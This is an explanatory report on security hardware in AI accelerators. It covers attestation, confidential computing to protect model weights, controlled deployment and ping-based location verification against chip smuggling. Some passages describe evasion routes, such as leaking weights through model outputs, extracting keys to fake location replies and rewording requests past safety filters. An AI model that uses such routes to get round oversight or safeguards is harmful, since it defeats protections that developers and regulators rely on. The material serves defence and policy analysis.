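# One on-chip security module for protecting AI model weights, enforcing export controls and limiting use

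## What the security hardware on an AI chip does, and why more tasks are proposed for it

An AI accelerator is a processor built for the arithmetic of AI models, mostly multiplying large grids of numbers. Nvidia's H100 has 80 billion transistors, and leading AI companies train their models on clusters that can exceed 100,000 such chips. Very few firms can produce them. Nvidia designs most of them, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures them, and ASML in the Netherlands supplies machines that TSMC needs. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) estimates that high-end AI chips for data centres made up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced as of 2023.

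An accelerator also carries a small amount of security hardware. Its security module, a protected part of the chip or a component attached to it, holds secret keys, checks the chip's low-level code and signs statements about the chip. Manufacturers include it to keep attackers from taking over the machine. Researchers and legislators have since proposed that such hardware also protect AI models from theft, show where a chip is, shut off a chip that lacks a valid licence and limit what a chip may compute.

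### Why anyone wants to guard models and chips

A trained AI model consists of its weights, a very long list of numbers that training has adjusted until the model performs well. A frontier developer spends hundreds of millions of dollars or more to produce them, but copying the file costs almost nothing. Someone who steals the weights can run the model, retrain it and remove the developer's safeguards against misuse. Encrypting the file on disk protects the weights only while they are stored, because an AI chip has to work on the decrypted numbers. While it does, the chip's security has to keep the weights secret.

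Governments also care about who gets the chips. In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, then the US national security adviser, called for "as large a lead as possible" in technologies such as AI, as CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* recounts. The next month the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China, and it widened the restrictions in October 2023. Chips that were already abroad remained useful. According to CSIS's *Understanding U.S. Allies’ Current Legal Authority*, the Chinese company DeepSeek reportedly trained one model on Nvidia A100 chips stockpiled before the 2022 rules took effect, and its R1 model on H800 chips, which the United States did not restrict until 2023.

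*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) points out that export rules of this kind also depend on somebody being able to check who uses a chip after its sale, notice when a chip passes through a third country to a forbidden buyer, and stop that buyer from renting equivalent computing power instead. The rules themselves provide none of these abilities. They also keep changing, and *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026) was still tracking shifts in February 2026.

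### One chip starting up

Suppose a data centre rents computing power to an AI developer, and one of its accelerators runs version 7 of the firmware, the low-level code that runs on the chip itself. Version 5 had a flaw that let an attacker read the chip's memory, and the manufacturer has since fixed it. Details differ between manufacturers, but the chip starts up roughly as follows.

In the factory, the security module generates two matching numbers, a private key and a public key. The private key stays inside the module, while the manufacturer enters the public key in a register. Only the private key can be used to make signatures that anyone with the public key can check. This pair is called the device key, and it gives the chip an identity. O'Gara and colleagues prefer that the module generate the pair itself. Alternatively, factory equipment can create the keys, copy them in and delete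 the original, but then the private key has existed outside the chip, even if only briefly.

When the power comes on, the accelerator can run only a short program that the manufacturer fixed in read-only memory. This program loads version 7 of the firmware from storage and computes its hash, a short fingerprint that changes if even one bit of the code changes. It then uses the manufacturer's public key to check the signature on the hash. If the signature is valid, the firmware starts and can check the next layer of software in the same way. Otherwise the chip does not start. Engineers call this procedure secure boot. The fixed program, the keys and the circuits behind them form the root of trust. Every other security claim about the chip depends on the root of trust, and nothing else on the chip checks it, so a mistake there undermines all of them.

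Secure boot alone doesn't stop an attacker from reinstalling version 5 of the firmware and exploiting its old flaw, because version 5 also carries a genuine signature. Rollback protection prevents this with a counter that can only rise. Once version 7 is installed, the module sets the counter to 7 and then rejects any lower version. The counter must keep its value when the power is off. O'Gara and colleagues discuss one crude but effective way to build such a counter, which is to burn a tiny fuse for each step. A burned fuse can't be restored, but the chip has a limited number of fuses, so the method suits counters that rise rarely.

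The private key and the current count sit in secure memory, which keeps its contents without power and which only the security module should be able to read or write. O'Gara and colleagues consider the ordinary configuration storage on today's chips nearly sufficient. The further tasks would require memory that can be rewritten more often and is better protected.

Once the chip is running, the developer, in another city, uses a process called attestation to decide whether to send it the weights. The developer's server sends the chip a random number, and the module replies with a signed message containing that number and the fingerprint of the firmware now running. The server checks the signature against the registered public key, confirms that the number is the one it sent (a replay of an old message would contain a different one) and compares the fingerprint with that of version 7. If everything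 matches, the server releases the key that decrypts the weights.

Attestation has two weak points. The module can sign only the measurement it receives, so if an attacker corrupts the measurement beforehand, the module produces a valid signature on false data. And anyone who extracts the private key can impersonate the chip from any computer, running any software.

The same techniques already work in ordinary products. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), gives examples. iPhones use on-chip mechanisms to block unauthorised apps, Google uses them to confirm remotely that nobody has compromised the chips in its data centres, and many multiplayer games rely on a security chip in the player's computer to prevent cheating.

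### The four functions, and whom each is meant to stop

Much of the appeal of giving the module more tasks is that each one seems to add little to what it already does. Secure boot already prevents the chip from running without a valid signature, so adding an expiry date to the check would create something like a licence. The module also sends a signed reply to a remote query during attestation, and timing that reply gives some information about how far away the chip is.

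*Weight protection* keeps the model's weights unreadable to anyone the developer has not authorised. AI developers want it, as do governments that fear the spread of powerful models. It has to stop outside hackers, rogue employees and, on rented machines, the data centre's operator. Confidential computing is meant to stop the operator by running the workload in hardware-protected memory that the operator cannot read.

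*Location verification* checks that a chip is where its owner says it is. In the most discussed version, a server at a known place sends the chip a challenge and times the signed reply. Since no signal travels faster than light, the delay sets a maximum distance between the chip and the server. The most likely users are export-control officials, who would use it against smugglers and the resellers who supply them. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that honest owners may also want it as a cheap way to show that they still have their chips.

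An *operating licence* is a signed, expiring permission that a chip needs in order to run, or to run at full capacity. Its advocates want governments, or manufacturers acting under government rules, to be able to make a chip useless after it reaches the wrong buyer. CNAS would also use the licence against an owner who refuses a legally required check. Intel On Demand, a commercial precedent, sells customers licences that unlock extra functions on chips they already have.

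A *workload limit* is a hardware-enforced rule on what or how much a chip may compute, such as a cap on the operations used to train one model. It appeals mainly to people who expect governments to regulate very large training runs or sign treaties about them. They want to stop a developer or a state from secretly exceeding an agreed threshold. Chip companies could also use workload limits to enforce their terms. Some customers have bought large numbers of Nvidia's cheaper gaming chips and connected them for AI training, which breaches the company's terms.

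These functions defend against different attackers. Chip security has traditionally protected the user from other people. O'Gara and colleagues observe that with location verification, operating licences and workload limits, the user becomes a possible attacker, one with physical access to the chip, time and tools. CNAS concedes that commercial security features are not typically designed to withstand a well-resourced attacker with physical access. Weight protection can involve either kind of attacker. A developer that guards its own data centre uses the module in the traditional way, but one that sends weights to somebody else's data centre must guard against whoever holds the hardware, as an export-control official must.

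### How the proposals grew together

In January 2024, *Secure, Governable Chips*, by Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers, set out the idea of using one module for several of these tasks. It proposed a hardened security module on every high-performance data-centre AI chip. The module would check that the firmware was valid and up to date and, where rules required it, that the chip had a current operating licence. If either check failed, the module would stop the chip from running. The up-to-date firmware could then enforce limits on use and support attestation. CNAS estimated that leading firms would need 18 months to four years to do the work, most of it on resistance to physical attack.

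RAND, a US research organisation, published a working paper the same month, *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*, by Gabriel Kulp and colleagues. Its subtitle refers to technical solutions to exempt chips from export controls, so that a chip with the right safeguards might be sold where an ordinary one could not. O'Gara and colleagues credit it with the ideas of licences that a chip checks without a network connection and of the "fixed set", a group of chips that communicate quickly with one another but only slowly with anything outside. In April the security blog struct (2024) noted that the CNAS and RAND papers proposed a similar solution and likened it to DRM, the technology that stops people from copying films and games. Later that month *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024) argued that a firmware update could add a minimal licence to existing chips within a year,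 if they had certain fairly common security features.

A more ambitious design followed in August 2024. The memo *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (2024) listed tasks for a single secure processor, ranging from encrypting weights to capping training runs. An interim report by Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2024), described the hardware: an extra processor (called the guarantee processor in later papers) between the accelerator and the outside world, with both chips inside a secure enclosure that responds to tampering. Several parties would have to sign each firmware update. The report presented the design as an extension of confidential computing, which companies already buy for their own protection.

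The memo suggested that checking rules on the chip itself would remove the need for chip registries, geolocation and inspections, and it listed a way to prove location only as an option. By April 2025, location had become more prominent. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025), the first of three flexHEG reports, covered all four functions and put location first on its list. It also acknowledged that early versions would probably need occasional physical inspections, and therefore a register of each chip's owner and location. The second report, *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), covered engineering options and set a target of deployment by 2027. The third dealt with international agreements.

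The April report also gives the clearest account of why the functions might end up on the same hardware. Petrie and colleagues expect two demands to converge: companies want to keep their models from being stolen, and the United States wants to enforce its export controls. They call this path hypothetical, and they based it partly on the AI Diffusion Framework of January 2025, which extended export controls to some model weights and set security conditions for certain foreign data centres. The Commerce Department announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the framework. The companies' demand for security did not depend on the framework, and the demand from export control continued, as members of Congress introduced chip-security bills covering location verification the same month.

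### What "one module" can mean

The question is whether the hardware that protects model weights can also verify a chip's location, require an operating licence and limit workloads, and whether the savings justify the added risks. The answer depends on what these functions share, for which there are four possibilities.

The tasks may share keys. The device key that signs an attestation for an AI developer can also sign the reply to a location check. Petrie and colleagues note in the 2025 report that location verification needs only a chip that can reliably prove its identity, so once a well-protected device key exists, most of the on-chip work is done. But a thief who extracts a shared key can fake both the attestation and the location reply.

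The functions may share a *processor*, with one small computer running the code that checks firmware, reads licences and counts operations. Each function can still have its own keys, but a bug in the licence code could expose secrets used to protect the weights.

They may share an *enclosure*. A tamper-responsive casing protects everything inside it, including two processors that share nothing else. FlexHEG separates some of its parts in this way, keeping the circuits that detect tampering and wipe the keys independent of the guarantee processor so that nobody can trigger them remotely.

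Or they may share an *update authority*, the person, company, state or group whose signature the module requires before it accepts new firmware or rules. This kind of sharing concerns who holds power over the module, and it doesn't require common hardware. Ansari describes a design that scatters thousands of tiny security blocks across a chip, each of which checks licences independently. The blocks have no common processor or enclosure, yet a single licence issuer could shut them all down by declining to renew their licences. Conversely, one processor could accept changes to its weight-protection code only from the manufacturer and changes to its licence rules only from a group of governments. Good engineering reasons for a common enclosure therefore don't justify giving one body sole authority to sign updates.

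## Protecting model weights with the chip's keys

Weight protection requires the fewest additions to the module of the four functions, because secure boot and attestation already provide much of what it needs. Chip companies sell it today as part of confidential computing.

In a 2024 RAND report, Sella Nevo and colleagues made the case for securing model weights. They recommended keeping fewer copies of the weights, giving fewer people access and using confidential computing to protect the weights in use. They also defined five security levels, SL1 to SL5. A developer at SL3 can probably stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees, while the highest levels are meant to withstand attacks by states. In September 2024, Belfield judged in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that no company had reached SL3.

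The advice has since become more concrete. RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation*, part of a later security guide, lists suitable products from AMD, Intel, Amazon and others. The Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry body under the Linux Foundation, defines confidential computing as computation in a protected environment that hardware enforces and attestation can prove, so encryption alone does not qualify. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) quotes this definition.

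AI developers want this protection on servers they don't own. On 21 October 2026 Nvidia launched a version for them, Confidential Bare Metal, according to the Chinese news portal Sina's *英伟达扩展机密计算服务，新增裸金属部署选项保护AI模型与数据* (2026). The developer gets whole machines to itself. Nvidia says the developer also runs and checks the software on them, so it doesn't have to trust the company that owns the infrastructure.

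### From an encrypted file to a running model

When a developer rents an accelerator in someone else's data centre, the weights pass through the server's ordinary processor, the CPU, on their way to the accelerator, so both chips need protection. In the most common arrangement, the CPU runs a confidential virtual machine, a simulated computer whose memory the CPU encrypts and isolates from the rest of the server. Even the hypervisor, the program the operator uses to manage virtual machines, cannot read that memory. Intel and AMD both make CPUs with this feature.

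Nvidia's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* sets out how the key reaches the machine:

1. The developer encrypts the weights and keeps the key on a key server outside the data centre. The operator receives only the encrypted file.
2. When the virtual machine starts, a small program inside it collects signed evidence from the CPU and the accelerator and sends it to the key server.
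3. The key server forwards the evidence to an attestation service, which compares it with a list of known-good measurements. This service can pass part of the check to Nvidia's or Intel's own verification service.
4. If everything matches, the program receives a token and exchanges it for the key.
5. The virtual machine decrypts the weights inside protected memory.

The accelerator signs its evidence with a private key that Nvidia fuses into the chip during manufacture. Nvidia's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* says this key is never exposed to software, firmware or the host machine. A developer who relies on the procedure no longer has to trust the data centre's operator, but still has to trust Nvidia's factory, its signed firmware and the maker of the CPU.

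The weights then have to cross from the CPU to the accelerator, which cannot read the virtual machine's encrypted memory. Nertney and Mandakolathur describe the usual solution. While starting up, the driver in the virtual machine and the firmware on the accelerator agree on a temporary session key, using a method that keeps the key secret even from someone who records their whole exchange. The virtual machine encrypts each block of data with the session key and puts it in a "bounce buffer", a stretch of ordinary memory that both chips can reach. The accelerator collects the block and decrypts it. The operator can also read the buffer, but sees only encrypted data. Each block carries a tag that exposes any alteration, and both sides count the blocks so that they can detect an old one sent again. When the virtual machine closes or the accelerator resets, the session key disappears.

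Sources disagree about whether the weights are encrypted in the accelerator's own memory. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) describes them as encrypted there. *The Serialized Bridge* (Yin and Wang, 2026), following an earlier analysis of the architecture, reports that access-control circuits block outside requests but that the memory is not encrypted. The difference doesn't matter against an attacker working through software, but it does against one who can physically access the memory and bypass the circuits.

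### What gets past the protection

A data-centre employee who copies the disk gets an encrypted file. Even an employee with full administrator rights can't read the virtual machine's memory, and the accelerator closes its debugging port and gives the server's remote-management controller only anonymous health data. The same barriers apply to the operator itself and to other customers on the same hardware. Together, these groups account for most of what a developer fears when it sends weights to a rented machine.

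Some of the developer's own staff could still take the weights. The person who maintains the list of approved software could approve a program that writes the weights to disk, and the key server's administrator could take the key. With this hardware, the people who run the key server decide who gets access, instead of the people who run the machine. The developer therefore needs ordinary safeguards against misuse by those people, such as requiring two signatures for any change.

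No form of memory protection prevents people from copying a model's abilities through its answers. The model has to answer its users, and anyone with permission to query it can collect the answers and train another model to imitate them. The second model may have much of what made the original weights valuable, even though its developer never saw them.

Approved software can also have flaws. Nvidia concedes that attestation shows which program is running but doesn't remove the program's vulnerabilities. An attacker who takes over the program that serves the model has access to the protected memory and could send the weights out disguised as answers. In one of Yin and Wang's tests, GPT-OSS-120B, whose weights file is 59 gibibytes, produced about 1,180 tokens (word fragments) a second in confidential mode. If each token can carry two bytes of stolen data, leaking the whole file would take about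 ten months from one such machine, or about three days from a hundred machines each sending a different part. Strict limits on output would slow the theft, as would blocking every other network connection from the server, but the developer has to add both because Nvidia's design doesn't cover network security.

Physical attack is the largest gap when the possible thief owns the building. Nertney and Mandakolathur say the design should resist "basic" physical attacks, such as inserting a device into the connection between the CPU and the accelerator to record the traffic. They put "sophisticated physical attacks" out of scope, and researchers have already published breaks of protected-execution hardware. The operator can also cut the power at any time, which stops the developer's service but doesn't expose the weights.

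### From one chip to a rack

The largest models don't fit on one accelerator, so protection that covers only a single chip is of little use to a frontier developer. In April 2025, Petrie and colleagues wrote that confidential computing on accelerators did not yet support workloads spread over several chips, though Nvidia had suggested that its next generation would. Confidential computing on accelerators now supports these workloads.

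Nvidia's Hopper generation, which includes the H100, offered only partial protection. When Nvidia released a mode called Protected PCIe, it explained that the mode assigns all eight accelerators in a server to one virtual machine, and that attestation covers the accelerators and the switches between them. But data travelling between the accelerators over NVLink, Nvidia's fast chip-to-chip connection, stays unencrypted.

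Blackwell, the generation after Hopper, encrypts NVLink for up to eight accelerators, but customers got this feature some time after they got the chips. In a thread on Nvidia's developer forum, *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*, a customer reported that NVLink didn't appear in an eight-chip confidential machine, and a reply promised support in a coming driver release. The customer later confirmed that eight-chip B200 systems worked. With Rubin, the third generation to offer confidential computing, Nvidia extends the protection to a full rack of 72 accelerators and 36 CPUs. Nvidia lists that rack as in full production.

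Outside tests confirm part of this. Asad and Grunseid ran and trained models on eight B200 chips in confidential mode. Yin and Wang joined two B300 chips in one confidential machine and moved data between them at 510 gigabytes a second. They also ran two such machines side by side on the same server, each with access only to its own pair of chips. A software fault kept them from completing their eight-chip test. Neither paper covers the Rubin rack.

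Yin and Wang also found a gap in the attestation of multi-chip B300 servers. The operator runs a program called Fabric Manager, which sets up the switches that carry traffic between accelerators. The customer can verify each accelerator and see whether the connections are healthy, but can't verify Fabric Manager or the routes it has programmed, and so still has to trust the operator for that part of the system. Yin and Wang suggest moving the program into a separate protected machine, which could then attest like the rest of the system.

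There is little evidence about protection beyond a single rack. A frontier training run spreads over thousands of servers, and neither paper measured traffic between servers. Asad and Grunseid expect this traffic to be harder to protect than traffic inside a server. Petrie and colleagues mention that Amazon was working on network cards to encrypt all traffic between servers in its own data centres. A developer can therefore protect a finished model that runs on one server with more confidence than a model still in training across a large cluster.

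Protection also varies between manufacturers. *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*, a Substack post by elsiejang1, reported that Google's TPUs, its own AI accelerators, did not yet support confidential computing. Anthropic uses TPUs alongside chips from Amazon and Nvidia. A key server can refuse to release keys to hardware that cannot attest, but a developer that needs that hardware will have to send the weights there anyway. The weights are then only as safe as they are on the least secure chip that holds them.

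### What the protection costs

Nvidia advertises up to 98% of normal performance. It tested a model with 397 billion parameters on a B300 server, using 14 combinations of prompt length and number of simultaneous requests. The model produced between 1.0% and 7.5% fewer tokens than normal, and only two combinations reached 98%. Losses were smaller with long prompts than with short ones.

Asad and Grunseid, who work at Confidential.ai, ran each workload twice on the same machine, with protection on and off. Yin and Wang, of Phala, made similar comparisons on B300 chips, but they had the server for a limited time and their main figures come from single runs. All four are independent of Nvidia, though both firms work in confidential computing.

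| Measured by | Workload | Loss of throughput |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Running a large model, tuned software | 1.0–7.5% |
| Asad and Grunseid | Running a large model on four chips, tuned software | about 1.5% |
| Asad and Grunseid | The same model on eight chips | about 3% |
| Asad and Grunseid | Running a model on one chip, standard software | 35–39% |
| Asad and Grunseid | Training on eight chips | 10–13% |
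| Yin and Wang | Running a model under a light, steady load | 1.1% |
| Yin and Wang | Running models under heavy load, default software | 13–28% |

The spread is wide because protection hardly slows computation but significantly slows communication. Yin and Wang timed the matrix multiplications that make up most of a model's work and found them 0.2% slower. Asad and Grunseid found that each command the CPU sends to the accelerator takes about 12 microseconds longer, a delay that adds up in software that sends many small commands. They built a test program that issues about 181 commands for each step of text generation, and protection raised the time per step from 2,644 to 6,358 microseconds. When they recorded the commands in advance and submitted them as a single package, the time rose only from 2,500 to 2,589 microseconds.

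Better software reduces other losses too. Yin and Wang changed one scheduling option and recovered 57% of the loss in one of their heavy workloads. Loading GPT-OSS-120B into a protected B300 took 287 seconds with the default loader and 8.4 seconds with one they had rewritten for confidential mode. Without such changes, the problem may grow with each generation, because a faster chip spends a larger share of its time waiting for data. The same workload lost about 10% on a slower Blackwell model and 26% on the B300.

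The overhead is harder to reduce in training, because the chips exchange intermediate results throughout a run and every exchange over NVLink is now encrypted. Asad and Grunseid attribute the whole 10–13% to this traffic. That is a substantial overhead for a frontier training run, and a developer with its own guarded data centre may decide against encryption. For running finished models on other people's machines, a few per cent seems a modest overhead, provided that somebody tunes the software.

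### Controlled deployment

The key server protects the weights from thieves and also limits how the operator can run the model, because it releases the key only to software the developer has approved. Suppose the approved software includes a filter that blocks requests for help with making biological weapons. If the operator deletes the filter and restarts the machine, the software's fingerprint no longer matches the approved version, so the key server withholds the key and the weights stay encrypted.

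Controlled deployment means that the weights can be decrypted only on approved chips that run the required safeguards. This protection already limits how people use a model, with no added hardware. Nvidia sells the main parts. In its reference design for running proprietary models on a customer's premises, the model's provider keeps the keys and releases them only after successful attestation. Neither the owner of the infrastructure nor the customer whose data the model processes can extract the weights. Nvidia says Dell and SpaceXAI use its confidential computing to protect proprietary weights on customers' premises.

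The limit applies only to one encrypted model. The operator can switch confidential mode off and run any other model on the same chip, and a regulator's workload limit would have to cover those models too. The fingerprint also proves only that the filter is present, so a user can still get an answer by finding wording that the filter misses. Nvidia notes that attestation typically happens once, at startup. If the developer removes a version of the software from the list, machines that already hold the key keep running until they next restart, unless the developer has designed the software to repeat attestation at intervals.

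Encrypted links between chips can similarly serve as a restriction. O'Gara and colleagues point out that a system that decides which accelerators may exchange data could also cap how many work together, which would limit the size of a training run.

Petrie and colleagues suggest that a leading developer could use flexHEG to let another state run its model on that state's own chips. The state would get private access that nobody could revoke, and the developer would know that the state could neither copy the model nor remove its safeguards. With today's key servers, a developer can revoke access by refusing the key at the next restart. To make access irrevocable, the chips would have to hold the key, under rules that the developer couldn't change alone. The chips would also have to withstand a government with unlimited time to open them, which is well beyond what Nvidia claims for its current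 products.

Petrie and colleagues also suggest that a state could prove that its civilian models run only in known civilian data centres and not in military systems. This would also require a way to check where the approved chips are, because attestation can establish which chip is requesting the key but not which building it is in.

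## Verifying where a chip is

To find out which country a chip is in, export-control officials now rely on trade records, intelligence, tips from industry and visits to buyers' premises. Tavenner's *Should We Track AI Chips?* (2026), an interview on the website of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), explains why these methods miss so many diversions. A chip may pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches its user, and each sale is an opportunity to divert it. Most of these chips also come from factories outside the United States, where American law enforcement is less able to notice a diversion or intervene.

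Indictments and press investigations have exposed more than ten smuggling schemes. C4ADS (2026), a Washington research organisation, found that restricted Nvidia chips still reach China through routes that include university purchases and shipments via Southeast Asia. The total is unknown, but Tavenner cites an estimate of more than 450,000 advanced chips in 2024 and 2025. *Diversion and resale* (2026), from the research institute Epoch AI, estimates with 90% confidence that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents were smuggled to China through 2025. One H100-equivalent is the computing power of one H100 chip. The median estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of all the AI computing power in China. The range is wide because most of the evidence concerns detected smuggling, but even the lower end is large, and it is close to what indictments and press reports already indicate.

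### How a timed reply limits the distance

Attestation lets a chip prove its identity to a distant server. Location verification adds a timer:

1. A landmark, which is a trusted server at a known place, sends the chip a random number and starts the timer.
2. The chip's security module signs the number with its device key and returns the signature.
3. The landmark stops the timer when the reply arrives, then checks the signature against the chip's registered public key.
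4. From the elapsed time, the landmark calculates the greatest distance at which the chip could be.

The chip can't prepare its reply in advance because the number is random. The landmark does the timing, so nobody has to trust the chip's clock.

The calculation in the last step is

d ≤ v(RTT − t)/2

where d is the distance from the landmark to the chip, v is the speed of the signal, RTT is the round-trip time, and t is the shortest time in which the chip can process the request. The division by two is there because the signal travels both ways. In optical fibre, light covers about 200 km per millisecond.

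Suppose a cloud company says that a chip is in its data centre near Kuala Lumpur, and a landmark in Singapore gets a valid reply after 12 milliseconds. The chip needs at least 2 milliseconds for processing, which leaves at most 10 for travel, or 5 each way. The chip is therefore within 1,000 km of Singapore. Jakarta and part of southern Thailand are also within that distance, so the reply doesn't confirm that the chip is in the company's building. It does rule out mainland China, because even the island of Hainan, in China's far south, is almost 2,000 km from Singapore and would be within range only if the reply took about 21 milliseconds or more.

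The true distance to Kuala Lumpur is only about 300 km. Real signals follow indirect cable routes and wait in routers, so the bound is nearly always much larger than the actual distance. These delays can make a chip look farther away than it is, but never closer. A smuggler gains nothing by slowing a reply, because that only widens the circle until it includes places where the chip isn't allowed. A chip that used to answer in 12 milliseconds and now takes 40 gives officials a reason to investigate.

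A smuggler would need to speed up the reply, so v must allow for faster links. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, warns about dark fibre, which is private cable that carries no other traffic and avoids the usual congestion and detours. Dark fibre could fool a system that infers distance from typical internet delays, but the formula above already assumes a straight, uncongested fibre. Radio links and some newer hollow fibres are faster still, with signals travelling at close to the speed of light in a vacuum (about 300 km per millisecond). A forum post, *AI compute governance verifying AI chip location*, uses this speed to set the maximum permitted round-trip time. In the Singapore example, this raises the bound to 1,500 km, which still excludes China.

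### Why the method is weaker near a border

Now suppose the chip is in Hanoi, about 140 km from the Chinese border. The Singapore landmark can't show that the chip is outside China. Hanoi is about 2,200 km from Singapore, farther than Hainan is, so any circle around Singapore that includes Hanoi also includes Chinese territory.

A landmark in Hanoi does better, but it has very little room for error. To exclude China, the signal's round-trip travel time has to stay below 1.4 milliseconds. If processing takes 2 milliseconds, a reply after 3 milliseconds shows that the chip is within 100 km of the landmark, and the chip passes. A reply after 4 milliseconds only shows that it is within 200 km, an area that extends into China, so a short delay in a busy router could make the chip fail.

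The processing time also matters much more in Hanoi. If the landmark subtracts 2 milliseconds but someone gets the chip to answer in half a millisecond, the calculated bound is 150 km too small. That error is harmless in Singapore, but in Hanoi it could let a chip on the Chinese side of the border pass. Subtracting nothing is safer and raises the Singapore bound only to 1,200 km. But the chip in Hanoi could then never pass, because its processing alone takes longer than the 1.4 milliseconds allowed.

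More landmarks help to some extent, since the chip has to lie inside every circle. Each landmark still needs a short, direct connection to the chip, and its operator has to make sure that nobody tampers with the landmark or moves it. The same equipment can therefore produce a clear result for Malaysia and a doubtful one for northern Vietnam. An official who treats the two results as equally reliable will either accuse honest owners in Hanoi or miss smugglers there.

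### What the check needs from the chip

The location check works only if the signing key stays inside the chip. If smugglers move the chip from Kuala Lumpur to Shenzhen, about 2,600 km from Singapore, its reply takes at least 28 milliseconds, including processing. A computer left in Malaysia can forward the landmark's number to Shenzhen, but it has to wait for the signature to come back, so forwarding saves no time. However, if the smugglers extract the key and copy it to that computer, the computer can sign the number itself and answer within the usual 12 milliseconds. The landmark then receives a valid signature after a short delay and cannot detect that the chip has moved.

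Each chip has its own key, so the smugglers have to repeat the extraction for every chip unless they find a flaw that lets software read the keys out. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel propose identifying a chip by small physical peculiarities of its hardware instead of a stored key. In small-scale tests, they recognised individual chips with up to 100% accuracy. Such tests can't show whether the technique works across very large numbers of chips or against people trying to imitate a fingerprint. If it does both, location verification would no longer depend on the key that protects the weights.

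Even if the key stays secret, the timed reply locates only the security module that holds it. If that module is a separate component on the circuit board, a smuggler might leave it in Malaysia and ship only the accelerator. Designers can prevent this by building the module into the accelerator or by making the accelerator unable to start without its own module.

As Petrie and colleagues noted, the chip mainly has to supply a well-protected device key. Location verification doesn't need encrypted memory or encrypted links between chips. It doesn't even need unaltered firmware, as long as the firmware can't read the key, because a chip in Shenzhen would still reply too late whatever code it ran. The rest of the system is software that passes messages to the module, a network of landmarks, and a register of the chips' public keys and intended locations.

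### Whether software alone is enough

IAPS reached much the same view in 2024, when it compared three ways of locating a chip. GPS can be accurate to about 3 metres, but satellite signals may not reach inside a data centre, and equipment costing about $200 can fake them. A chip can also report which wireless networks or phone masts it detects, which may locate it to within 50 to 500 metres in a city, but this method relies on insecure public infrastructure and would typically need an added antenna. Timed replies are far less precise, at roughly 10 to 1,000 km, but much harder to fake.

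IAPS concluded that chip companies could probably add timed replies through software alone, and that setting up such a system and running it for several years would likely cost less than $1 million. It suggested starting with chips at particularly high risk of diversion. CNAS (2025) also recommended that designers add software that lets owners prove a chip is not in China. *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (Dorsey, 2026), a Heritage Foundation commentary, reports that the method has been demonstrated on Nvidia's H100, which was designed before anyone planned to sell location verification.

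"Software alone" means that nobody has to add parts to the chip. It assumes that the chip already has a protected key, and no software update can make a poorly protected key harder to extract physically. IAPS also limited its conclusion to showing that a chip is not in a restricted country, which it called the anti-smuggling problem. It considered it harder to find a chip that could be anywhere in the world, a problem with several unresolved issues. Even for the easier task, IAPS left the placement of landmarks to later work and acknowledged that a moderately or highly capable adversary could still manipulate the results. The $1 million figure is best read as an estimate for a modest first system.

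### CSET's assessment

The most thorough evaluation so far is CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, which Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen published in September 2026. They required a method to meet four criteria:

- verifiability
- accuracy
- security
- repeatability

They applied these four criteria to in-person, mail and video inspections, to inventory-management tools, and to geolocation by satellite, network surroundings and ping. Only in-person inspections and pings met all four. Every other method failed on security, and some also failed on verifiability or accuracy.

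CSET then compared the costs of the two methods that qualified, pings and in-person inspections. According to Tavenner's interview with Feldgoise, the team simulated more than 10 million scenarios and estimated what each method would cost and how many diverted chips it would detect in every one. Inspections did not find more diverted chips per dollar than pings in any scenario. Pings also scale better as the number of chips grows, because one landmark can query many chips while an inspector has to travel to each site. CSET describes the cost of location verification as feasible but "non-trivial".

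That is less optimistic than IAPS's estimate, probably in large part because the two organisations assessed different things. IAPS priced a software system for showing that chips are outside restricted countries. CSET assessed a working enforcement programme, in which somebody has to keep records of every chip, run the servers and follow up suspicious results. Both agree that pings are the best available form of geolocation and that they suit existing chips. The simulations show which method detects more smuggling for the money, but the programme's value also depends on how many smugglers it deters, which Feldgoise calls unknowable.

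CSET recommends initially letting companies choose any method that meets the four criteria, while industry develops and tests different versions. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) could then require whichever worked best or leave the choice open. Inspectors would visit sites where a ping raised suspicion, because a late reply alone doesn't prove that anyone has broken the law.

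The study also wants one body to know each chip's intended location and check it for as long as the chip is in use, even after several resales. This could be BIS, the chip's designer or a trusted third party. Without such a body, responsibility would pass from one owner to the next until it reached the smuggler, who has no reason to report anything. A single record also makes silence informative. A smuggler can simply keep a chip off the internet, so that it never answers a ping, and officials will notice only if they know which chips ought to be answering. Some silent chips will be broken, in storage or on networks that their owners have deliberately isolated, so silence too calls for an inspection before an accusation. (Making an unresponsive chip stop working would require an operating licence.)

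CSET recommends that a third party certified by BIS run the landmarks and the servers that collect the results, regardless of who keeps the record. A chip designer that ran them would be checking its own customers and would lose sales if it found too many violations.

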